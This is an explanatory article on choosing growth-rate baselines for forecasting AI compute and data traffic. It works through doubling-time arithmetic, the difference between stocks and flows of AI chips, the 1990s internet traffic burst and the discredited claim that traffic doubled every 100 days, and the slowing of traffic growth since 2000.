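# Steady or accelerating growth as a baseline for forecasting AI compute and data traffic

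## Growth rates, doubling times and what is being forecast

Forecasts of how much computing power AI will use and how much data networks will carry usually start from a past growth rate and assume that the pattern will continue. The result is the baseline, an estimate made before adding special knowledge about things like a new chip design or a shortage of electricity. Every baseline depends on a reference class, the set of past cases that supplies the pattern. For AI, the reference class might be the last few years of AI chip sales or the record of an older technology such as the internet.

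Chip buyers, power companies and cable operators need such forecasts because they commit money long before they can use what they are paying for. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated set of estimates from the research organization Epoch AI. Someone planning a data center for 2030 therefore has to pick a growth rate by about 2028, and a small error in the rate becomes a large error in the plan. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown 3.3× a year since 2022. Its newer estimate, for the period since 2024, is 2.5× a year. Over four years the lower rate multiplies a quantity by 39 and the higher one by 119. The uncertainty in the 3.3× estimate matters even more than the revision, because its 90% confidence interval runs from 2.7× to 4.1×, and over four years those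 rates multiply a quantity by 53 and 283.

### Growth factors and doubling times

A growth factor is a quantity's value at the end of a year divided by its value at the start. A quantity that rises from 100 to 250 in a year has a growth factor of 2.5 and has grown by 150%. Factors are less ambiguous than percentages above 100, because readers can take "250% growth" to mean either 2.5× or 3.5×.

When the record covers several years, the usual summary is the compound annual growth rate, or CAGR. It is the single yearly rate that would lead from the first value to the last:

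growth factor = (last value / first value)^(1 / number of years)

The CAGR is this factor minus one, as a percentage. *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* (Brodsky, 2026) gives a four-year CAGR of 23% for the capacity of international internet links. Since 1.23⁴ is about 2.29, capacity somewhat more than doubled. The formula uses only the first and last values, so a quantity that goes 100, 400, 400 has the same CAGR as one that goes 100, 200, 400, although the first has stopped growing. Epoch AI got its 3.3× by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all the quarterly sales figures, but this method also gives only one rate for the whole span.

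Doubling time is the same information in another form. If a quantity has growth factor *g*, then after *T* years it has grown by *g* to the power *T*. Set that equal to 2, take natural logarithms on both sides, and *T* comes out as ln 2 / ln *g*; SOWISO's *Unlimited growth*, a university course page, has the derivation. In months:

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

| Growth factor per year | Growth per year | Doubling time | Multiple after four years | Example |
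|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23× | 23% | 40 months | 2.3× | International internet bandwidth, 2022–2026 |
| 2× | 100% | 12 months | 16× | A yearly doubling |
| 2.5× | 150% | 9 months | 39× | AI computing power sold per quarter, since 2024 |
| 3.3× | 230% | 7 months | 119× | The same quantity, earlier estimate, since 2022 |
| 5× | 400% | 5.2 months | 625× | Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 |
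| 12.6× | 1,160% | 100 days | about 25,000× | A claim about internet traffic from the late 1990s |

Two common shortcuts give inaccurate results at these growth rates. The rule of 70 estimates the doubling time in years by dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate. At 23% a year it gives about 37 months instead of 40, which is tolerable, but at 150% it gives under 6 months when the correct figure is 9. The second shortcut is adding growth rates when the growth factors should be multiplied. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of fast AI progress, the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 2.25× a year, the product of growth in chip efficiency (1.35×) and chip production (1.65×). Adding 35% and 65% gives 100% growth, or a doubling each year, so the stock after three years would be 8 times its starting size instead of about 11.

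Epoch AI also quotes growth in orders of magnitude (OOM), or powers of ten, partly because the logarithms of growth factors can be added. Growth by a factor of 2.5 a year is 0.40 OOM a year, and growth by a factor of 5 a year is 0.7.

### Steady growth, bursts and acceleration

Steady growth means growth by the same factor every year, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. For forecasting, growth should be called accelerating only when the yearly factor keeps rising, which makes the line bend upward on a logarithmic scale. People often describe steady growth as accelerating too, because each year adds more than the last and the line curves upward on an ordinary scale. A burst is a period of faster growth after which the rate falls back.

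Here is an invented series for each.

| Year | Steady: ×2 every year | Burst: ×2 for two years, then ×1.5 | Accelerating: ×1.9, ×2.1, ×2.3, ×2.5, ×2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 190 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 399 |
| 3 | 800 | 600 | 918 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 900 | 2,294 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 1,350 | 6,194 |

The steady, accelerating and burst series are indistinguishable at the end of year 2. By year 5, the accelerating series is nearly twice the steady one and more than four times the burst one.

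Real data are harder to read than this because they contain errors. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimates, most 90% intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 either side of the central figure. An error that stays the same from year to year matters little here, because it shifts the whole line without changing the slope, but one that varies can easily hide the difference between 190 and 200. For example, Epoch AI's sales series shows some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

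An analyst who suspects the rate has changed can fit a trend with a breakpoint, a date at which the line may take a new slope. This describes the past better but doesn't show how long the new slope will last. In the burst series, a breakpoint at year 0 would fit the next two years perfectly, but the forecast for year 5 would still be 3,200, while the series reaches only 1,350.

### Quantities that forecasts mix up

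A growth rate is useful only if it describes the quantity being planned for, and several quantities in this field are loosely called "compute" or "capacity".

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model, whereas a chip's computing capacity is the number of operations it can perform per second. Epoch AI attributes the growth of training compute to more chips working in parallel, longer training runs and better chips. Training compute can grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a while, because a developer can use a larger share of that supply for one run and train for longer.

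Leading developers' computing power can grow faster than the world total only for a limited time. In an illustration from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), two leading developers start with 20% of the world's AI computing power between them and quadruple what they have every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only slightly faster than the total.

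Installed compute is the capacity of all the AI chips in place on a given date. New compute is the capacity of the chips sold in a period, usually a quarter. Analysts measure both in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI converts other chips by dividing their peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

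These figures come from specification sheets, and another measure can give a different growth rate for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that over one year, 8-bit capacity grew 2.6×, while the capacity to run AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps) grew 4.6×. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, but the power capacity of its data centers only tripled each year, because newer chips do more work per watt. A utility that used the 4× figure to plan for electricity demand would build too much capacity.

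Traffic is the volume of data carried in a period, measured for example in exabytes (billions of billions of bytes) a month. Published totals depend on where the data is counted. In *Despite the rise of mobile broadband* (2023), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, uses "traffic" to mean end-user internet traffic. For fixed lines, the ITU specifies that traffic be measured at the subscriber's access point. That figure excludes data that a company sends between its own data centers.

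Bandwidth is the rate at which links can carry data, in bits per second. Brodsky (2021), in *What's the Difference Between Traffic and Bandwidth?*, compares it to the lanes of a highway, with traffic as the cars. A link of one terabit per second (Tbps) that ran full for 30 days would carry about 0.32 exabytes. Links rarely run full, so traffic on the same link can double if average use rises from 25% to 50%.

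Even "bandwidth" can mean several things. For international links, ITU (2017) separates average usage over the year from the capacity that operators have equipped by the end of it. For submarine cables, Burdette (2025), in *What's the Difference Between Lit Capacity and Potential Capacity?*, also distinguishes the capacity an operator has switched on from what the cable could carry with more equipment. The choice of statistic makes a large difference. Brodsky, who works at the research firm TeleGeography, gives a total of 2,259 Tbps for international internet bandwidth in 2026, while the firm's *Used International Bandwidth Reaches New Heights* gives more than 6,400 Tbps for 2024. Most of the gap probably arises because the larger figure includes the private networks of companies such as Google and Meta.

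### Why an installed total and yearly sales grow at different rates

Installed compute is a stock, like the water in a bath, and new compute is the flow from the tap. If nobody retires any chips, the stock's growth factor in a given year is 1 plus the year's sales divided by the stock at the start of the year. Suppose that a country begins with 5 units of installed compute:

| Year | Sold during the year | Growth factor of sales | Installed at year's end | Growth factor of installed total |
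|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | 15 | 3.0× |
| 2 | 25 | 2.5× | 40 | 2.7× |
| 3 | 25 | 1.0× | 65 | 1.6× |
| 4 | 20 | 0.8× | 85 | 1.3× |

In year 3 sales are flat, but the installed total still grows by more than half. In year 4 sales fall by a fifth, but the total grows by almost a third. A slowdown shows up in sales first, so a chipmaker that watched only the installed total would notice it late. A power company that watched only sales might conclude in year 4 that electricity demand was about to shrink.

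If sales grow by a constant factor each year for long enough, the installed total grows by nearly the same factor, and the difference between the two rates stops mattering. AI chips have not quite reached that point. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while new compute grew 2.7×. The two rates are close because most of the stock was sold recently. When sales grow 2.5× a year, the last two years account for 84% of everything ever sold. For the same reason, Epoch AI expects that retirements of old chips have had little effect on the total so far.

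Stocks and flows are easy to confuse. The 3.3× estimate of January 2026 appeared under a statement about "total available computing capacity", which is a stock, but the regression behind it used quarterly sales, which are a flow. Chips also take time to start running after they are sold. Epoch AI puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips start running one quarter after sale, about 16 million of those were running by then; if they take two quarters, about 12 million were.

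### Where AI data moves

A network forecast needs to specify a location as well as a growth rate, because AI systems move data in several places and traffic may surge in one without affecting another.

The first is traffic inside a cluster, the group of linked chips that trains or runs a model. During training, the chips constantly exchange intermediate results. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the largest systems now have more than 100,000 chips. This exchange stays within the site, so it creates demand for switches and short cables there but does not appear in internet traffic statistics.

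Data also moves between data centers when operators copy training data or finished models to another site, or spread one job over several sites. This data travels over a wide-area network (WAN), the links between sites, cities and countries. Many cloud companies run private backbones for this traffic, and Brodsky notes that these bypass the public internet, so a count of public traffic leaves out the data they carry.

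Some of those links cross borders, mostly through submarine cables. TeleGeography attributes almost three-quarters of used international bandwidth in 2024 to content and cloud networks. The final links are the access lines and mobile networks that connect users, and ITU measures traffic there.

Data from one chatbot request may pass through several of these places or only one. If a user in Nairobi gets an answer from a data center in Dublin, the data crosses an access line and an international link. If the provider serves the same answer from a site in Nairobi, the same amount of data crosses the access line but none crosses the international link.

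## Network traffic to 2000: yearly doubling and a two-year burst

Traffic on the main US internet links roughly doubled in most years of the 1990s, but it grew about a hundredfold over the two years 1995 and 1996. A claim then spread that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Prominent people in the industry were still repeating it in 2000, although traffic had been doubling about once a year since 1997.

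### Research networks before the web

The ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Defense Department and the forerunner of the internet, also had a burst of growth. It carried about 100,000 packets (small blocks of data) a day in October 1971 and 30 times as many by August 1973, according to figures that Paxson (1994), *Growth Trends in Wide-Area TCP Connections*, takes from the network researcher Leonard Kleinrock. Traffic therefore grew by a factor of about 6.4 a year, doubling every four and a half months. Growth then fell to about 25% a year, which Paxson finds unsurprising because the network was by then close to capacity.

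Growth in the number of hosts, the computers attached to the internet, slowed more gradually. Mark Lottor's counts from August 1981 to January 1992 fit growth of 140% a year over the whole period but 100% a year over the last three years. By October 1993 the three-year rate had fallen to 85%. A forecaster who used the whole-period rate as a baseline in 1992 would therefore have multiplied the number of hosts by 2.4 each year, when the current factor was about 2 and falling.

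Some networks grew more steadily. Traffic on USENET, a system of online discussion groups, rose by almost 80% a year for nine years, which Paxson calls striking. Most of that growth came from new sites. The number of sites grew about 60% a year, while traffic per site grew only about 10%. Traffic entering the Energy Sciences Network (ESnet), which links US Department of Energy laboratories, doubled every year from 1990, according to Leighton's brochure *ESnet* (2000). The brochure also mentions possible further growth of more than 1,000-fold within five years because of proposed research programs. That would require traffic to quadruple every year, rather than double as it had over the previous decade.

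Paxson's own measurements at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory between 1990 and 1994 help explain how traffic could grow much faster than the number of machines. Each year, the number of hosts at the laboratory grew about 30%, while email connections grew 70% and the volume of file transfers doubled. Some of this growth came from employees new to the internet and some from existing users using it more. Paxson warns that one site cannot represent the whole internet. But his data did contain a sign of the coming burst, since connections to the World Wide Web, then a new service, multiplied about 300-fold a year for two years.

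### Estimating traffic on the US backbones

Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated how much data crossed the US backbones, the long-distance links that join local networks. *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1999) used data up to the end of 1997, and *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) extended the series to 2000. The estimates are for each December, in terabytes (TB), or trillions of bytes. Growth factors from 1998 onward compare the midpoints of the estimated ranges.

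| Year | Traffic in December (TB) | Growth factor over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | – |
| 1991 | 2.0 | 2.0× |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 2.2× |
| 1993 | 8.3 | 1.9× |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 2.0× |
| 1995 | unknown | unknown |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 92× over two years, or 9.6× a year |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 1.7–2.7× |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | about 2× |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | about 2× |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | about 2× |

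The figures up to 1994 are measurements from NSFNET, the backbone that the US National Science Foundation funded. The first figure is a small extrapolation because the data began in March 1991. The foundation closed NSFNET in early 1995, just as the burst began, and traffic moved to commercial carriers, most of which published little or nothing. Nobody knows how much of the growth came in 1995 and how much in 1996, and any figure for the size of the burst is based on comparing a measured total with an estimated one.

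The NSFNET total also excludes the traffic that commercial backbones were already carrying in 1994. Coffman and Odlyzko believe this was a small share of all traffic. Even if it was as much as a third, the burst would shrink from 92-fold to about 61-fold, which is still nearly 8× a year. The missing traffic therefore makes the exact size of the burst uncertain, but not whether it happened.

Coffman and Odlyzko estimated total backbone traffic for December 1997 in several ways. As a plausibility check, they calculated that about 20 million home accounts, each online for 25 hours a month and downloading 5,000 bits per second, would generate about 1,000 TB a month, and that offices should at least double that. The five largest public exchange points, where carriers hand traffic to one another, together carried about 1,200 TB a month. They assumed that half of all backbone traffic never left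 its carrier and that 40% of the rest crossed private connections. That left 30% for the public exchanges, which put the total at about 4,000 TB a month. The carrier MCI reported 170 TB a week. If it had 20% to 30% of the market, as most people thought, the total was between 2,500 and 3,700 TB a month.

These methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, but they depend on guesses about market shares and routes. The exchange-point method gives 1,800 TB for mid-1996, more than the table's 1,500 TB for December 1996.

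Coffman and Odlyzko allow for this uncertainty by using "doubling" to mean growth of anywhere from 70% to 150% a year, which is a very wide range for a forecaster. Other estimates from the period varied just as much. *Internet growth* cites an estimate of about 200% a year from the consultancy RHK and one of about 100% from a joint study by J.P. Morgan and McKinsey, which was based partly on Coffman and Odlyzko's work. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, thought traffic had doubled every 12 to 18 months after the burst. All of these estimates are far below the tenfold yearly growth of 1995–96.

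### What the burst consisted of and why it ended

Coffman and Odlyzko give four causes of the two-year burst, though they admit they have no precise data. Web browsers became easy enough for the general public to use. Subscribers to online services such as AOL, CompuServe and Prodigy began using the internet. Web pages full of pictures replaced the text on those services, which raised a connected user's data rate from a few hundred bits per second to a few thousand. Flat-rate plans also led people to spend about three times as long online.

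Because these changes multiply, none had to be enormous. If data rates rose tenfold while hours online and the number of users each tripled, traffic would grow 90-fold. However, Coffman and Odlyzko wrote in their first study, in spring 1998, that AOL's flat-rate plan had been running for about a year and a half. Most of the extra hours at AOL must therefore have come after the burst, so new users and richer pages probably contributed more than this arithmetic suggests.

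Other series from the same years also suggest that newly connected households caused the burst. The host count rose 4.2-fold between October 1994 and January 1997, or 1.9-fold a year, which was no faster than before, although Coffman and Odlyzko warn that host counts are unreliable. At the University of Waterloo in Canada, which already had good connections, incoming traffic rose 3.2-fold between April 1995 and March 1996 and 1.6-fold over the next year. Traffic on Merit, a network for educational institutions in Michigan, rose 3.5-fold during 1995. Coffman and Odlyzko see nothing unusual in the growth at such places, but the yearly figures do contain a bump, though a much smaller one than on the backbones.

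Internet traffic could grow a hundredfold because it used the much larger phone network. Home users dialed in over existing phone lines, and carriers already had long-distance equipment built for voice. Even at the end of 1997, US internet backbones carried at most 4,000 TB a month, compared with about 40,000 TB for long-distance calls. By the end of 2000, the backbones carried 20,000–35,000 TB a month and long-distance calls accounted for 53,000 TB. Coffman and Odlyzko concluded that the phone network could not easily support another hundredfold increase.

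Most of the causes were also one-time changes. A subscriber can switch from text to pictures only once, and after an online service has connected its customers to the internet, further growth has to come from new customers or heavier use.

Engineers who ran the networks remember a shortage of capacity as well. In *off-topic*, Odlyzko (2010) asked the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group what growth people in the industry had seen at the time. His summary of the replies attributes the slowdown of 1997 partly to this shortage. Equipment makers did not yet have routers and optical gear that could handle the traffic, and local phone companies were slow to supply lines. Kim (2010), one of those who replied, recalled that backbones were late in moving beyond lines of 45 megabits per second (Mbps) and that demand built up in the meantime. Kim thought total traffic could have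 grown about tenfold in 6 to 12 months once the upgrades came, at some point between 1996 and 1998.

Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates are consistent with a tenfold jump only in 1996. They also suggest that the shortage was not the main reason for the slowdown, because traffic should then have surged again when the new equipment arrived. Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that commercial backbones grew from the equivalent of 400 or 500 lines of 45 Mbps each in mid-1996 to about 2,100 at the end of 1997, yet traffic only doubled in 1998. Their ranges are wide enough to allow for a tripling that year, but not another tenfold rise. Growth probably slowed because the one-time changes had ended, and the shortage made the drop sharper.

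### Why traffic might double every year

Coffman and Odlyzko proposed that doubling every year is the natural growth rate of internet traffic. They compared it to Moore's law, the regular increase in the number of transistors on a chip, which also results from economics and habit rather than a law of nature.

Their explanation is a feedback loop. Users who find the internet valuable press for a faster connection, and administrators hold out for a while to protect their budgets, then upgrade. With the extra capacity, administrators relax restrictions such as limits on email attachments. New applications that need the extra speed appear, traffic grows, and users start asking for the next upgrade. Technology was improving fast enough to sustain this. The transmission capacity of a fiber was about doubling each year, and so was the total capacity of the disks that manufacturers shipped, so there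 was always more data that people might want to send. The pace at which people adopted new products and services limited how fast traffic grew, because most take five to ten years to catch on.

The account is least convincing on prices. Coffman and Odlyzko report that the price of data transmission rose through most of the 1990s, so falling prices cannot explain why traffic doubled in those years, though they might have helped it keep doubling later. Coffman and Odlyzko hoped that networking would develop like the PC industry, where buyers spent somewhat more each year and got far more computing power for it.

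The best evidence for the loop comes from networks that kept good records. On the link between the United States and SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, traffic grew 88% a year from May 1996 to February 2001. Capacity grew 165% a year over the same period, in big steps that had little effect on traffic. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of the badly congested link in December 1998, traffic grew faster only briefly. Internet traffic at Telstra, Australia's dominant carrier, almost exactly doubled each year between November 1997 and November 2000.

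JANET, the British academic network, shows how easily people could overestimate traffic growth. When it doubled its transatlantic capacity to 90 Mbps in May 1998, traffic rose by less than a third, according to the daily statistics that Coffman and Odlyzko checked. But a press release soon after the upgrade announced that afternoon usage had passed 80 Mbps, which would lead a reader to assume that traffic had doubled almost overnight.

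All this supports steady growth better than it supports a factor of 2, because the loop is also consistent with yearly factors of 1.5 or 3. Coffman and Odlyzko describe older data networks, mainly private lines between company offices, that grew only about 30% a year from the 1970s into the 1990s. During part of that time the world's installed computing power nearly doubled every year, so more computing did not bring a matching increase in traffic. They suggest that high cost, poor quality and a lack of common standards may have held data transmission back, and that the internet removed some of these obstacles.

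They also call their law more fragile than Moore's, since user behavior can change much faster than chip manufacturing. A single workstation could fill a university's 45 Mbps connection if someone set it to send data continuously. Even so, they judged in 2001 that the safest assumption was growth close to 100% a year for the rest of the decade. Some analysts were already predicting that growth would slow to about 50% a year by around 2005.

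### The claim of a doubling every 100 days

Internet traffic doubled roughly every 100 days in 1995–96, which is growth of 12.6× a year. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published that rate as an estimate by UUNet, one of the largest backbone companies and later part of the telecom group WorldCom. Odlyzko traced the department's figure to a white paper by the company Inktomi, which credited Mike O'Dell of UUNet. Coffman and Odlyzko noticed that Inktomi's data went no later than the end of 1996, so the rate was over a year out of date when the department published it.

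O'Dell may not have been talking about internet traffic at all. Odlyzko argues that between 1997 and 2001 O'Dell and John Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's internet business, were usually describing the capacity of UUNet's own network. In a talk in May 2000, O'Dell said this capacity doubled every four months. He measured it by multiplying the speed of the links by their length, so a new route raised the total even if it carried hardly any data. At the end of 2000 he wrote in an email that each year traffic was doubling while capacity grew eightfold. When the engineer Bob Lucky asked Sidgmore about traffic growth after Sidgmore's presentation in May 1998, Sidgmore gave figures for capacity, apparently thinking that was the question.

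Former colleagues remember it differently. Jessica Yu, who had worked at UUNet, wrote in Odlyzko's thread that she had heard O'Dell present the 100-day figure and understood him to mean traffic, but only UUNet's. Randy Bush, another engineer, remembered O'Dell saying "every nine months" and said O'Dell remembered it that way too. Odlyzko knew of no document from the time that gave the nine-month figure.

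The claim that reached the public was about the whole internet, whatever O'Dell meant. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote in a book published in 2000 that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. That autumn James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and that U.S. fiber supply therefore could not meet demand within the next few years.

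Odlyzko showed in *Internet growth* that traffic could not have doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. At that rate, it would have grown 16-fold a year and almost 17-million-fold over the six years. NSFNET carried about 15 TB a month at the start, so the backbones would have been carrying about 250 million TB a month by the end. Divided among 500 million users, a generous count for the whole world, that is 1.5 Mbps per user around the clock. Most users had modems with a top speed of 0.028 Mbps and used them for less than an hour a day.

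Some people answered that the claim applied to capacity. Odlyzko calculated that this would have required more than 600,000 coast-to-coast links of the fastest kind then in common use, far more than all the existing fiber could carry. Doubling every 100 days gives a somewhat less absurd result, but traffic would still have grown about 4-million-fold, and each user would have needed roughly 0.36 Mbps day and night, over ten times what a modem could deliver.

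In March 2000 Keith Mitchell, executive chairman of the London Internet Exchange (LINX), said that traffic there doubled "every hundred days or so". In *Internet traffic growth*, Odlyzko checked LINX's own statistics for the preceding year and found that traffic had taken more than 200 days to double. Old LINX press releases, which a member of its staff found for the 2010 thread, support his finding. Peak traffic rose from 200 Mbps in April 1998 to 2,000 Mbps in March 2000 and 5,000 Mbps in January 2001, or a doubling about every 210 days.

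Even that rate was faster than the growth of the internet as a whole. LINX's membership grew by about two-thirds between March 1999 and March 2000, and Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that traffic per member grew only about 120% that year. Figures from individual carriers and websites can also overstate overall growth. AT&T's internet traffic was growing about 4× a year around 2000 because it was taking market share from rivals. One engineer in the thread had worked for a web company whose outgoing traffic rose 1,000-fold in two years. Yu pointed out that each carrier could measure only its own backbone, so nobody could measure total internet traffic.

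Engineers from the largest carriers remembered growth much closer to Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates. Kim had seen traffic double in 9 to 14 months, with the shorter times mostly between 1996 and 2000. Jeff Young considered 9 to 12 months reasonable and thought the 100-day figure might have reflected a short spike, when a carrier connected a backlog of customers after an upgrade. Min (2010) recalled that traffic between UUNet and other carriers had grown 3.5×, apparently per year, for about two years. The engineers were recalling events from a decade earlier, and those who replied were not a random sample. Still, doubling in 9 to 14 months corresponds to growth of about 80% to 150% a year, almost the same range that Coffman and Odlyzko had estimated by other methods.

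According to Odlyzko's summary of the replies, newcomers at small companies tended to believe the claim, while veterans at large carriers were sure by the late 1990s that it was false. Some veterans kept quiet in public because they did not want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. Others found the claim useful because nobody looked closely at expansion plans when they thought the internet was growing explosively. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) quotes Odlyzko's estimate that the industry spent $200 billion worldwide on unnecessary networks.

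AT&T's internet division was telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year, unaware that two researchers at the same company had published an estimate that it only doubled. At the end of 2000 the division's managers called in Odlyzko, one of the two, to explain the difference. He persuaded them, and they agreed to stop using the higher figure. To his surprise, many of them seemed disappointed, even though the lower figure meant AT&T was gaining market share. The belief that they were falling behind had helped them get money from the rest of the company.

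## Network traffic since 2000: the growth rate falls

The yearly doubling of internet traffic did not last through the 2000s. In his 2008 slides *The Exaflood*, Odlyzko put growth at mostly 50–60% a year, both in the United States and worldwide. Growth has slowed further since then, and most measures are now between 15% and 30% a year.

Odlyzko's figures also allow a rough check on the forecast he and Coffman made in 2001 that traffic would keep doubling about once a year. He put US internet traffic at the end of 2006 at about 2 GB per person per month, or roughly 600,000 TB a month for 300 million people. Their estimate for December 2000 was 20,000–35,000 TB. Traffic had grown 17- to 30-fold in six years, or about 60–76% a year. Doubling every year would have multiplied it by 64. Odlyzko wrote in *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic* (2017) that actual traffic had falsified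 the prediction. He submitted that paper in 2015, and by then growth in industrialized countries was 20–30% a year.

Few people could have known in 2008 how far traffic growth would fall. Odlyzko's slides include forecasts of annual growth of 18.5% from the carrier Qwest, 40% from the equipment maker Cisco and about 100% from the research firm Nemertes. Over five years, those rates would multiply traffic by about 2.3, 5.4 and 32.

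### Measured growth by period

Nobody measures all internet traffic, so any long record has to combine series that cover different things. TeleGeography surveys network operators about links between countries. Cablefax, a cable industry publication, reported TeleGeography's results for 2008–12, and Data Centre Solutions' *Global Internet bandwidth rose by 28% in 2022, nearing 1 Pbps* covers the pandemic years. Mauldin's *International Bandwidth Demand Surpasses 6.4 Pbps* (2025) gives the firm's figures for used international bandwidth, which include private networks. ITU estimates end-user traffic, most recently in *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025).

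| What the series covers | Period | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet traffic, US and world | About 2008 | 50–60% | Odlyzko |
| Internet traffic, industrialized countries | About 2015 | 20–30% | Odlyzko |
| International internet traffic (average) | 2011 | 39% | Cablefax |
| | 2012 | 35% | Cablefax |
| | 2019–20 | 47% | Data Centre Solutions |
| | 2021–22 | 29% | Data Centre Solutions |
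| | 2022–26 | 24% | Brodsky |
| International internet bandwidth | 2008 | 68% | Cablefax |
| | 2012 | 40% | Cablefax |
| | 2022 | 28% | Data Centre Solutions |
| | 2026 | 23% | Brodsky |
| Used international bandwidth, with private networks | 2020 | 45% | Mauldin |
| | 2024 | 29% | Mauldin |
| End-user traffic, fixed and mobile | 2019–22 | 30% | ITU |
| End-user traffic, fixed lines only | 2021–25 | 16% | ITU |
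| End-user traffic, mobile only | 2021–25 | 19% | ITU |

Every series that goes back far enough shows slower growth than it once did, but the growth rate may have stopped falling. International internet bandwidth grew 23% in 2025 and again in 2026, when it reached 2,259 Tbps. TeleGeography's *The State of the Network* (2026) describes the last couple of years as a leveling out.

In ITU's totals, annual growth in fixed-line traffic hit a low point of 10% in 2022, when traffic reached 4.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes). Traffic rose to 5.1 zettabytes in 2023, and ITU's *Growth in Internet traffic remains strong* (2024) estimated 6 zettabytes for 2024. A year later, ITU raised that estimate to 6.2 and estimated 7.3 for 2025. Growth has therefore been about 16–18% a year since 2022, with no sign of a further decline.

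These ITU totals are partly estimates, because only 29% of countries reported fixed broadband traffic and 37% reported mobile traffic, according to ITU.

### How little one year can mean

ESnet, the US Energy Department's science network, has an unusually long traffic record, so it is useful for judging how much growth varies from year to year. Odlyzko's slides give the traffic that ESnet accepted each June from 1990 to 2007. That traffic grew 85% a year on average, but growth in single years ranged from zero to 174%. The year without growth ended in June 1996, in the middle of the burst of traffic growth on the commercial backbones.

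ESnet's traffic grew 20% in the year to June 2001 and 140% in the following year. Extrapolating the 20% rate from June 2001 would have given a forecast of about 130 TB for June 2007, while extrapolating the 140% rate from June 2002 would have given about 8,100 TB. The actual figure was 2,670 TB, about 20 times the first forecast and a third of the second. Between June 2000 and June 2005, traffic grew 13-fold, compared with the 1,000-fold growth within five years that ESnet considered possible in its 2000 brochure.

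ESnet's traffic rose 4%, from 1.7 exabytes in 2023 to 1.77 exabytes in 2024. ESnet calls this increase "unusually low" and says data for 2025 indicate a return to rapid growth, but it gives no figure. Growth probably swings like this partly because a few laboratories send much of the data. Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, sent 136 petabytes (0.136 exabytes) in 2024, more than any other site. If it had sent twice as much, the network's traffic would have grown 12% instead of 4%.

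Longer comparisons are more reliable. ESnet carried about 55 times as much traffic in an average month of 2024 as in June 2007. That is growth of 27% a year over 17 years, compared with 85% a year over the previous 17. The 2007 and 2024 figures may not count traffic in the same way, but an error of a factor of two would only change the later rate to 22% or 32%. ESnet's growth has slowed about as much as the commercial internet's, and the 4% growth in 2024 adds very little evidence of this.

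Traffic on a single commercial network can also depart from the overall trend. The bandwidth provider Cogent reported that its traffic fell 1% in the second quarter of 2008, after growing about 75% in 2007, according to Data Center Knowledge. Total internet traffic was still growing about 50% a year then.

### The pandemic and other bursts

South Korea also had a burst of traffic growth around 2000, when broadband spread there. The blog Memex quotes Odlyzko's Minnesota Internet Traffic Studies, which compared it to the American burst of 1995–96. Traffic briefly doubled about every 100 days and then appears to have doubled yearly for several years.

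The pandemic caused a much smaller but worldwide burst. Average international internet traffic grew 47% between 2019 and 2020, a jump that Brodsky, quoted by Data Centre Solutions, called "a one-off phenomenon". Growth from 2018 to 2022 averaged 30% a year, so the other three years must have averaged about 25%. The jump therefore left traffic nearly a fifth higher than it would have been with steady growth of 25%.

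Even a burst of this size can make a baseline inaccurate. A forecaster who used the four-year average in 2022 would have expected traffic to grow 30% a year. It grew 24% a year over the next four years, so the forecast for 2026 would have been about a fifth too high. A forecast based on the 25% average of the ordinary years would have been almost exactly right.

The jump on home connections was probably larger. ITU put fixed traffic in 2019 at 1,991 exabytes, and *Internetski promet snažno raste diljem svijeta*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, gives ITU's figure for 2020 as about 3,100. That is a rise of 56%, although the two figures may come from different revisions of ITU's data. Part of the rise was mobile traffic that people moved onto home Wi-Fi. The weak growth of 2022 was as poor a guide to the next three years as the jump had been.

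### Why growth slowed

Traffic grows when more people use the internet and when each of them uses it more. The number of users can no longer grow quickly. ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, up only about 3% from 6.1 billion in 2025. Many new users live in poorer countries where people use less data. In Latin America, subscriber numbers are growing very modestly and most of the increase in traffic comes from heavier use per subscriber, according to TeleGeography analysts in *Bandwidth demand continues to grow at slower rates*, a post for LACNIC, the region's internet address registry.

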